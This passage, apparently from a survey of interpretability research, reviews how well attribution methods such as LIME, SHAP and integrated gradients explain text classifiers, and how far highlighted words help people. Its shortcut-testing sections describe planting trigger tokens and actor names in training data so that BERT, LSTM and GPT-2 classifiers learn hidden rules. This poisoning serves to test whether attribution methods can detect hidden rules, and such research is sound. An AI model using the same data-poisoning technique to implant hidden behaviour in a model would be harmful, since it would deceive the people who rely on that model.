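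Rewording the prompt can change the result more than switching models does. For GPT-2 on sentence pairs, three prompts gave attention win rates of 64%, 96% and 66%. GPT-2 chose the right label only 31% to 34% of the time, about as often as guessing among three labels would, so a model can have a high win rate without being able to do the task.

### Larger models

Heyen and colleagues asked whether larger models have better explanations. They used LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a relative of BERT, from 22 million to 304 million parameters. They used three datasets: MNLI and e-SNLI, which contain sentence pairs, and CoS-e, which contains commonsense questions with five possible answers. The table shows the smallest and largest models. Overlap is the number of words that both LIME and people highlighted, divided by the number that either highlighted.

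| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, smallest | Comprehensiveness, largest | Overlap, smallest | Overlap, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.785 | 0.823 | – | – |
| e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.778 | 0.282 | 0.256 |
| CoS-e | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.233 | 0.230 |

The largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset, but this is weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful. The scores come from 100 texts per dataset, with standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.03, so only the increase on CoS-e is clearly larger than the noise. The scores are also not normalised by the model's original probability. A probability of 0.4 can fall by at most 0.4, so a larger model can score higher just because it is more confident in its answers.

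Overlap with human highlights did not improve with model size, although the larger models were more accurate. Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME's explanations are partly misaligned with the models' internal processes. But a model can become more accurate by using evidence that people don't highlight. The gain in accuracy on e-SNLI was also small, from 92.0% to 93.2%. Basu and Chakraborty later found almost no correlation on e-SNLI between overlap with human highlights and the win rate (absolute value below 0.04 for all three models tested).

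*Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) compares RoBERTa with Vicuna, a large language model based on LLaMA, giving each only eight labelled examples. Because raw areas under the masking curve are not comparable between models, the paper divides each area by the highest possible performance times the number of steps. This puts the scores on a common scale, but it doesn't correct for how many words a model relies on. In the example with two linear models, the areas would still be 0.25 and 0.10.

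On 100 texts per dataset, neither RoBERTa nor Vicuna had better faithfulness scores overall. RoBERTa scored better on tweets and Vicuna on sentence pairs, with all three attribution methods: attention, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values. Lower scores are better, and with Shapley values RoBERTa scored 0.01 on tweets and 0.11 on sentence pairs, while Vicuna scored 0.02 and 0.00.

The 2026 win rates show no clear effect of model size either. Averaged over the four datasets, attention with deletion had a win rate of 60% for both the smallest model, GPT-2, and the largest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The three models with 7 billion parameters had between 65% and 76%. Training may matter more. All four models tuned to follow instructions or to chat scored at least 65%, and the three without such tuning scored 60% or less, but the seven models differ in many other ways, so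 these results don't establish that tuning caused the difference.

Models of different sizes also rely on different words. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) applied LIME and SHAP to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two sentence-pair tasks. The models often had very different top words for the same text, although the overlap was greater with SHAP than with LIME. Developers who test explanations on a small model to save computation therefore can't assume that those explanations apply to a larger one.

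Size has a clearer effect when the model writes the explanation itself. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested models that had to name the words important to their own answers. Faithfulness generally rose with size and was very poor for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Falcon. However, Mistral, also with 7 billion parameters, was much better than every other model at naming important words for sentiment. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, in which a model describes how the text would have to change for it to answer differently. Faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models may simply be better at writing explanations, whereas LIME uses the same procedure for models of any size.

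The strongest commercial models usually give outsiders no access to gradients or attention, so Basu and Chakraborty removed steps of the written reasoning instead of words. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4, on six tasks with two measures. The raw score and the comparison with random steps led to different verdicts in 53 of the 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. On sentiment, for instance, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.86, but the selected steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

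## Tests where the right answer is known

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four attribution methods to a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction for a sentence containing the word "eastwood". The size of the gradient gave the word the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could not have used these scores to find out whether it did. Removing words may not answer the question either, because different removal tests give conflicting results. Another approach is to arrange the data so that the developer knows beforehand which words the model relies on, or knows that there is nothing to learn.

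### Planting a token that decides the label

Bastings and colleagues plant a shortcut in the training data, meaning a rule that works there but that nobody would expect to hold elsewhere, like the link between "caltech" and atheism. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, for example a single token that decides the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the token at a random place, and set the label to whatever the token dictates. Add the copies to the original data, which grows by 20%. Make a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
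3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly all the planted test texts right and that the second does no better than chance.
5. Compute word scores for the planted test texts with each attribution method.
6. Count how often the planted tokens rank at the top.

If the token "#0" stands for "negative", the text "worth the #0 effort to watch" gets the label "negative" although the sentence is favourable. Two harder shortcuts require a pair of tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if a particular third token also appears in the text. In the other, every text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first decides the label. For these two shortcuts, the researchers also added single special tokens to ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone doesn't indicate the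 label. Real shortcuts can have this form. For example, sentiment classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where both numbers and their order matter.

The fourth step makes the answer known. Models trained on the mixed data averaged 99.9% accuracy on the planted texts, while models trained on the original data got 50%, so only the planted tokens could have produced the difference. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because it shows what a model relies on, which words that people have highlighted as evidence can't do.

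### Which methods found the tokens

Bastings and colleagues used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They compared BERT with an LSTM, a recurrent network. The table shows each method's precision, averaged over the three datasets. Precision is the share of planted tokens that the method ranked at the top of its list (first place for one token, the first two places for a pair). A random ranking would score below 0.1 on average.

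| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
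| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT is among the worst for the LSTM. Gradient times input found the single token every time for the LSTM, but less than half the time for BERT. A method that works on the simplest shortcut may also fail on a harder one. On long reviews, the precision of gradient times input for the LSTM dropped from 1.00 to 0.35 when the token needed a second token as context. These figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences mean little.

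The first two rows use the same gradient. In BERT, each token has 768 slopes, one per coordinate of its embedding, and the developer has to turn them into one number. The square root of the sum of their squares gives the gradient's size, while averaging lets positive and negative slopes cancel. With two coordinates and slopes of 3 and −4, the size is 5 and the mean is −0.5. Slopes of −3 and 4 give the same size but a mean of +0.5.

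The average ranks suggest that the errors come from scores with the wrong sign. On long reviews, the mean slope put the single planted token first in 41% of texts, yet the token's average rank was 132, worse than the 120 of a random order. This can only happen if the token often ranks near the very top and often near the very bottom. Gradient times input shows the same pattern in BERT, with a precision of 0.59 and an average rank of 106. Ranking by the size of the scores and ignoring their signs would probably have improved some of these results, but it can't show whether a word counts for or against the label.

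Smaller choices also affected precision. For integrated gradients in BERT, explaining probabilities instead of logits cut precision for the single token in Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to 0.27. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed almost nothing. LIME's precision on the same comments rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 1.00 with 3,000. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words than when it used the mask token or deleted them. Bastings and colleagues think choices like these explain why another team, which had averaged the coordinates, found a planted token only 12 to 13% of the time.

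### Sentences that differ only in gender

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built their test, *GECOBench*, from ordinary English rather than planted tokens, which are strings no writer would use. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote each one in a female, a male and a non-binary version. The male version of "She touches the heart of her Aunt" is "He touches the heart of his Aunt" if only the words for the subject change, and "He touches the heart of his Uncle" if all gendered words do. The classifier has to identify the version, and only the altered words are related to that label, so they are the right answer.

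The score, called mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on the altered words. Suppose a text has four words with attributions of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the first two words are altered. Mass accuracy is then 0.9. Missing the second word carries no penalty, because the model may need only one of the altered words. For comparison, Wilming and colleagues also scored each word without a model, using the covariance between its TF-IDF value and the label, which is closely related to activation patterns.

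They trained different parts of BERT on the task, along with a small attention model that had never seen any other text.

| Parts trained on the task | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, only the subject's words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT, new classification layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT, classification layer and embeddings from scratch | 99.8% | 96.6% |
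| BERT, classification layer and fine-tuned embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT, everything | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| One-layer model, everything from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

When all gendered words were changed, mass accuracy was highest for the two BERT models whose embeddings were trained while the attention layers stayed fixed. It was lower for the model with only a new classification layer and for the fully fine-tuned model, the kind developers normally use. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, but no method matched the simple covariance. On the one-layer model, nearly all the methods did much better, and gradient times input came close to the covariance.

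Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings carry gender bias from pretraining, which draws attributions away from the altered words. If a model has learned to associate "kitchen" with women, "kitchen" can get a high score even though it occurs equally often in all three versions. This is plausible, but the results have another possible explanation. When the attention layers are fixed, training mainly adjusts the embeddings and is likely to adjust those of "he", "she" and "they" the most. The model's sensitivity may therefore concentrate on these words whether or not training has removed any bias.

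The test also defines the right answer by the data, not the model. If a biased classifier uses "kitchen", a faithful attribution should highlight it, but the test would score it lower for doing so. The same applies to suppressor words. A low score can therefore mean that the attribution method is poor or that it accurately shows what a poor model uses, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot tell which from the attributions.

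Integrated gradients did best here but did badly on planted tokens in BERT, partly because of the measures used. If "she" has a score of 3 in a ten-word sentence and each of the other words has a score of 1, "she" ranks first, so precision is perfect, but mass accuracy is only 3/12 = 0.25. Measures based on a share of the total therefore put methods that give every word a sizeable positive score, such as the size of the gradient, at a disadvantage.

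### Random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated texts of exactly 20 tokens and labelled them at random, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset consisted of "table", "the" and full stops in random order, another of full stops and commas, and a third of different punctuation marks, shuffled. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on 8,000 texts from each dataset, with ten random seeds. The classifiers did no better than chance on new texts.

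For each of 1,000 test texts, the researchers recorded the top word according to six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP, the gradient, integrated gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. If the attributions were unbiased, the top word would fall equally often on each of the 20 positions and on each kind of token. The researchers pooled the results from the ten seeds and measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The distance would be about 0.45 if the top word were the first token in half of all texts and evenly spread in the rest. The table shows averages over the six methods.

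| Texts | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word type, BERT | Word type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled punctuation | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's top words depended less on position than BERT's in 13 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset, but more on word type in 15 of the 18. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two biases. With only two models, the pattern could equally be a coincidence of their designs. ModernBERT encodes the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, which might make position matter less, but the two models also differ in size and pretraining data.

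The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in most cases, reaching 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas. Integrated gradients was much more even across positions on the same texts, at 0.11 and 0.16. In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the beginning of the text. It also differed most from the other methods in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

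To rule out chance as the source of these patterns, Kamp and colleagues simulated models whose top words were purely random. The real models' distributions differed from seed to seed significantly more than the simulated ones did. This shows that each seed has its own preferences, but it doesn't show that all ten share the same ones. The better evidence for shared preferences is that pooling the seeds did not cancel them out.

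It is less clear that these preferences are errors. Random labels ensure that position is unrelated to the label, but the trained model may still use position. A network that has learned nothing useful still produces slightly different outputs for different texts, and if those differences depend mostly on the first token, an attribution that ranks that token first is faithful. It is hard to defend all six methods this way, because they disagreed about the same models, though some of the disagreement may arise because they define importance differently.

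Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not help detect the bias. On shuffled punctuation, both were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, because the models' outputs barely changed whatever was removed. A sufficiency near zero normally counts as excellent, so a developer who looked only at that number might think these explanations were good.

The position bias was smaller when the models had something to learn. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences into one text, using either three that stated a cause or three that did not, and included all six orders of each triple. BERT and ModernBERT both achieved F1 scores above 0.98. A method without position bias would place its top word in the first, middle and last sentence equally often. BERT's top words were slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For those texts, ModernBERT's distances from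 an even split were 0.01 to 0.03. For texts with causal statements, they ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. The preferences may therefore matter most when the evidence in a text is weak.

### Retrained and randomised models

Another kind of test changes the model and keeps the text the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for images and justified it with the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The gradient of this model is $(w_1, w_2)$, so replacing the weights with random ones changes the explanation. If an attribution method's scores stay the same after the weights are randomized, they can't be describing what the model has learned.

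Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, adapted the idea to BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both, on four datasets. They trained each classifier twice, with different random starting values for the layers on top of the pretrained network. They also copied the first classifier and replaced the copy's top layers with random ones. To compare two models on a text, they took the quarter of the tokens with the highest scores for each model, then divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either.

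For one film review, both trained models predicted "positive". The first model's top six tokens were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie", and the second's were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two pieces of "deftly". The lists share two of their ten distinct tokens, an overlap of 20%. The table gives averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

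| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and copy with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy inputs | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

With the three gradient methods, a trained model's attributions were about as similar to those of its randomised copy as to those of a second trained model. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, and only KernelSHAP clearly passes the test.

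The randomised copy, however, keeps the whole pretrained network of the first classifier, including any layers fine-tuned for the task. On short film reviews, the copy of BERT got 21% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it still separated favourable from unfavourable reviews but mostly with the labels swapped. Because the two models share nearly all their computation, their explanations ought to overlap.

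Zafar and colleagues used the size of each token's score, not its sign, and this choice also affects the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised BERT layer by layer from the top and compared signed scores from integrated gradients. The typical similarity fell to about zero as soon as they had randomised the first layer. Random top layers can reverse a word's effect without making the word unimportant, so the signed scores change while the list of words with the largest scores, ignoring sign, can stay the same. Their text experiments covered only a handful of sentences, but they show that whether a method passes the test can depend on how the developer compares the scores.

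Zafar and colleagues also removed words in order of importance and recorded how many had to go before the label changed. For BERT on short film reviews, with KernelSHAP's scores, the label changed after 22% of the tokens were removed in the trained model and 26% in the randomised copy, against 61% and 49% with random scores. A faithful attribution should find the words that affect the copy's output too, though Zafar and colleagues treat the good result there as another warning. The result shows that a high faithfulness score is no evidence that a model has learned anything worth explaining.

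### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The result for the two trained models is harder to dismiss. They gave the same label to 88 to 98% of test texts, and Zafar and colleagues call them almost functionally equivalent, so one would expect their explanations to match. The objection is that models can agree on the test texts for different reasons.

This can happen even with linear models, as with "customer" and "service" earlier. Models that divide the weight differently between the two words give a review the same score when the words occur together, but different scores when only one appears.

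Integrated gradients scores depend only on the function that a network computes, not on how the network is built. Two models with the same output for every possible input would get the same scores, apart from errors in approximating the integral. An overlap of 56% is therefore evidence that the models compute different functions, not that the method has failed.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) take this view in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models for the same data. Müller and colleagues trained 20 recurrent networks on the same news articles in the same order, varying only the starting values. The networks averaged 91% accuracy and produced nearly indistinguishable outputs, but their attributions differed widely. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks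 used different strategies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports the same for models that differ only in their starting values.

Some of the variation can come from the attribution method's sampling. Müller and colleagues found that KernelSHAP and LIME gave noticeably different scores when run twice on the same model with few samples, and that the default settings of a popular software library were too low for many models. A developer should repeat the method on one model before comparing models. If a word ranks first for only one model, deleting it and running both models will show whether the difference is real.

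Because of this variation, even a faithful highlight describes only the training run it came from. It doesn't establish that the word is needed for the task or that the classifier will still use it after retraining. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that people who get the same decision from a linear model and a tree-based one may have to change different things to get a better decision.

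### From planted words to natural text

A planted token is unusually easy to recognise because it has no earlier meaning, it alone determines the label, and no other word duplicates it. Leemann and colleagues' artificial reviews, in which each word has a known weight, are similarly simple. In natural reviews the evidence is spread over many words that affect one another, so a method that finds planted tokens may still rank ordinary words badly.

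Removal tests on natural text favour other methods over the size of the gradient, even though it was almost perfect at finding planted tokens in BERT. When Zafar and colleagues removed words from short reviews in order of gradient size, they had to remove 50% of the words to change BERT's label, compared with 38% for integrated gradients and 22% for KernelSHAP. Part of the gap may be due to gradient size having no sign, which can lower a method's score in removal tests. A method that is good at finding one decisive word can still rank the other words poorly.

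Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a less extreme shortcut. They put one actor's name into a few favourable film reviews and another's into a few unfavourable ones, about 0.3% of the training set, and trained GPT-2 on the whole set to classify reviews. Adding the "bad" actor's name to favourable reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, so the name mattered in many reviews but did not decide all of them. They then compared the score of this name with the scores of random names in the same places. LIME and the researchers' own method both separated them better than integrated gradients did. Their method finds the attention components that push hardest towards a label and traces their output back to tokens. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. They did not test scores based on the size of the gradient.

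Gradient size has had some success at finding a shortcut that nobody planted. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, chose it for its results on planted tokens. They took 2,500 long film reviews that BERT had labelled negative, of which 245 contained a numerical rating such as "4/10", and grouped them by their five highest-scoring tokens. In one group, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, and these were half of all the reviews with ratings. Grouping the reviews by how strongly their words were associated with the predicted label failed, because a digit like "3" occurs in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. Integrated gradients also did poorly, as it had on planted tokens. The ratings outside the group found with gradient size may not be misses, since a rating may not affect the prediction when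 the rest of the review is negative enough.

Ratings in film reviews are easier to recognise in a list because developers have known about them for years. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained models that verifiably relied on planted signals and found attributions and two other kinds of explanation ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background in an image. Attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a signal when it did not. The protocol of Bastings and colleagues does not measure such false alarms, because every text in its planted test set contains the shortcut and the model always uses it. The protocol is most useful to a developer who already suspects a particular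 kind of shortcut and can plant a similar one in the same kind of model before choosing a method.

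## What people can do with highlighted words

Finding the words that a model relies on is useful only if people can then do something with them. Researchers have measured four outcomes in experiments:

- predicting which label the model will give a new text, which makes the model simulatable;
- editing a text so that the model becomes less confident or changes its label;
- doing the task itself better, for example spotting more fake reviews;
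- finding the explanation convincing or useful.

An explanation can help people do one of these things without helping them do the others. For example, someone who always copies a good classifier's answers does the task well without understanding the classifier.

### Predicting the model's label

Prediction experiments can easily go wrong. If a sentiment classifier is right 81% of the time, people can match most of its labels just by reading the reviews and ignoring the explanations. An explanation displayed beside the text in question can also give the answer away. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids both problems. The classifier had mislabelled half the texts, so judging each review correctly would give a score of only 50%, and the explanations belonged to other texts:

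1. Participants study 16 examples with the classifier's labels but no explanations.
2. They predict its labels for 16 or 32 new texts.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the labels of the same new texts again.

In another version, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw a text with its label and explanation and predicted the label of an edited copy.

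Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics took part. They worked with either short film reviews or a table of personal records from which a neural network predicted income. Before seeing any explanations, they correctly predicted 63% of the labels for the reviews. LIME, which showed five words with their weights, raised this by 1.0 percentage point across the two versions of the test. The best of the five methods, a combination of the other four, raised it by 3.8 points. None of the five methods produced a statistically significant change on the reviews. On the table of records, LIME produced a significant gain of 11.3 points.

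The result for text is imprecise, with a 95% interval for LIME of about −9 to +11 points. But the contrast with tabular data makes sense, because every record has the same columns, so an explanation of one person's record applies to the next. Two reviews may share very few words.

Highlights of a review also cannot show how the classifier will respond to words added in an edit, because those words are not in the original. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The label changed to negative when an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, with a constant of 0.91, so a participant who added up the numbers would have expected the label to stay positive.

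### Editing reviews to change the label

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, thought predicting a label might be too hard a test after only a few examples, so they also asked people to change the model's output. They used the genuine and fake Chicago hotel reviews described earlier. People correctly identify only about 60% of these reviews, while logistic regression on TF-IDF values reached 87.8% accuracy and BERT 89.8%.

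The 173 participants, recruited online, each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each review, they first guessed the model's label. They then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in its label, and saw the model's new output after each edit. The edits could not change what the review said about the stay, so participants could shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about a rude receptionist. Highlights appeared only during training, after the participant had guessed, and updated with every edit.

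Seven groups of about 25 people worked with different models and highlights. For two of the BERT groups, Arora and colleagues trained a linear surrogate to imitate BERT's labels on another 13,700 hotel reviews. The surrogate agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw words highlighted according to the surrogate's coefficients. The other also saw a list of the surrogate's 20 strongest words for each label. The table gives the results in percent, except for falls in confidence, which are in percentage points.

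| Model and help during training | Labels predicted | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test | Labels changed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no help | 53.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Logistic regression, coefficients | 54.5 | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| BERT, no help | 57.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
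| BERT, surrogate's coefficients | 60.5 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| BERT, surrogate's coefficients and word list | 55.7 | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

No kind of help significantly improved participants' predictions, even for the linear model, whose coefficients describe it exactly. Participants had plenty of opportunity to learn, because their edits, an average of 7.5 per review, showed them the model's output for about 225 different texts.

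The linear model's coefficients helped people edit during training, when they could change the highlighted words. It is less certain that people learned anything they could use later. Arora and colleagues call the test-phase increase from 5.9 to 8.9 points significant at the 0.05 level, but their table of estimated effects marks it as significant only at the 0.1 level, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 that includes zero. The estimated gain from the surrogate's coefficients without the list was 5.0 points, and its interval, from −0.7 to 10.7, also includes zero. With the list, the estimated gain was 14.3 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9, well above zero.

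LIME did poorly even though participants used its highlights. When participants in the LIME group first replaced a word in a review, they chose one from the top fifth of LIME's ranking 67% of the time, more often than with any other kind of highlight. But edits to those words reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to the words that integrated gradients or the surrogate had ranked highest.

### Why a word list may teach more than highlights

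People need to know less about a classifier to change its label than to predict it. Suppose a linear model adds 0.6 to the log odds of "fake" for each "Chicago" in a review and 0.5 for each "my", and the other words add up to −1.5. If each of the two words occurs once, the log odds are −0.4 and the label is "genuine". Someone who knows only about these two words would probably predict "fake" and be wrong. But without knowing anything about the other words, they could change the label by mentioning Chicago once more, which raises the log odds to 0.2.

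A highlight marks only words that are already in the text, so it can help people choose what to delete or replace, but not which new words to put in. Arora and colleagues' list gave people 40 candidates. About 18% of the insertions in the test phase contained a word from the list, although it was no longer on the screen.

A list is also easier to remember because it was the same for all 20 training reviews, while a highlighted word might appear in only one. A linear surrogate gives a word the same sign every time, but LIME's score for a word can change sign between reviews, which leaves the reader with no simple rule to learn.

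The benefit might come from showing a list, from using a linear surrogate, or from both. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no group had the list without the highlights and nobody tested a list made by averaging BERT's own attributions over many reviews. The surrogate's words do affect BERT, though, because people who had learned them changed BERT's label in almost a third of the test reviews.

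### Spotting fake reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) used the same hotel reviews to measure whether help from a classifier makes people better at the task itself. The classifier, a linear SVM on word counts, was 87% accurate. Eighty people received each kind of help, and each person saw three training examples before judging 20 reviews.

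Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without indicating which label they supported, improved this slightly. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when people saw the classifier's label, to 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the ten words, and to 74.6% when the label came with a statement that the classifier was 87% accurate instead of the heatmap.

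The heatmap seems to have worked mainly by persuading people to follow the classifier, which they did 78.7% of the time. If they had followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have been

$$0.787 \times 87\% + 0.213 \times 13\% \approx 71\%$$

which is only slightly below the observed 72.5%. Highlighting random words also made people follow the label more often, 73.4% of the time. The real heatmap did significantly better, so its words had some value, but much of the effect did not depend on which words were highlighted. With a worse classifier, the same trust would have led to more mistakes.

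In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people the classifier's patterns before they judged reviews, in three experiments with 480 participants each. In the first, people studied written guidelines, ten examples with explanations, or both, and then judged reviews without help. Accuracy was about 60% after every kind of tutorial. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples were significantly better than no tutorial, so selecting the examples carefully brought no visible benefit.

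In the second experiment, everyone studied the guidelines and examples, and most also had help while judging reviews. Highlights in a single colour did not significantly improve accuracy. Highlights in two colours, green for words associated with genuine reviews and red for words associated with fake ones, raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the classifier's label brought no further significant gain.

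Lai and colleagues see two-coloured highlights as a way to help people while leaving the decision to them. But the colours partly reveal the label, since anyone who sees eight red words and two green ones can guess what the classifier decided. That may explain why the label added so little. Only 26 of the 320 participants who had two-coloured highlights beat the classifier on their 20 reviews.

The third experiment compared words from the SVM with words from BERT, the more accurate model (90.9% against 86.3%). People did best with the SVM's words, worse with BERT's words chosen by LIME, and worst with BERT's words chosen by attention. All the differences were significant, and a tutorial helped in each case. Attention was at a disadvantage because its weights have no sign, so its words could be highlighted in only one colour. LIME's words had two colours, like the SVM's, so comparing those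 two is fairer. The SVM's advantage may be because its patterns are easier to learn, or just because ten coloured words reveal its label more reliably than BERT's.

In interviews with 16 students before the main experiments, all 12 who had studied examples were confused about why the words had been highlighted. Seven relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One judged reviews by whether they contained "my husband", "I" or "Chicago", but had no idea why those words should indicate a fake review.

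### Sentences instead of words

A highlighted sentence keeps the context that single words lose. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared highlighted sentences with highlighted words on long film reviews and on Wikipedia articles labelled as promotional or neutral in tone. The study used SHAP to find the words or sentences most important to a BERT classifier and highlighted about 10% of each text. Online workers then had to identify the true label without seeing the classifier's prediction.

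| Highlights | Film reviews, accuracy | Wikipedia articles, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Highlighted sentences worked better than highlighted words on both tasks. Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly more effective, but neither difference met their threshold of p < 0.017, which corrects for multiple comparisons. The p-value was 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia articles. On Wikipedia, people with sentence highlights took about a third less time than those with word highlights, although times varied widely within each group.

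Both kinds of highlighting made people less accurate on film reviews than having no highlights. These reviews are easy to judge, and highlighting a tenth of the text may encourage people to skip the rest. Hotel reviews are different because people's accuracy without highlights is already close to chance, so it can't fall much.

Sentence scores were also more stable in some respects. Zafar and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison of two trained BERT models on film reviews, using sentences as well as words. The top-scoring quarter of sentences was identical for both models in 53% of the reviews, but the top-scoring quarter of words never was. This comparison favours sentences because a review has far fewer sentences than words, and shorter selections can match more easily. On the Wikipedia articles, word selections overlapped more than sentence selections.

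### Whether people can tell what helps them

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants also rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system had made its decision. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.8, but its estimated benefit was the fourth largest of five. Participants who rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 were not clearly better at predicting the label of the edited text, with an estimated difference between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

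Lai and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their tutorials. About 90% of people who had both guidelines and examples called the training useful. This was significantly more than among people who had random examples, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The opposite mismatch can also occur, as it did with the pie charts for puzzling words such as "problems".

Researchers still evaluate explanations by asking people which they prefer. In *CafGa* (2025), for example, participants chose which of three attributions they found most helpful. Two were computed automatically, and a person created the third with the paper's software. Such choices can show which display people would choose to use, but the earlier experiments give little reason to think that display would also help them most.

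### Misreading the colours

All these experiments assume that people perceive roughly the importance the colours are meant to show. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this by colouring words at random, so that only the shade indicated a word's importance. Fifty people each saw 150 short English reviews and rated how important one word in each had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

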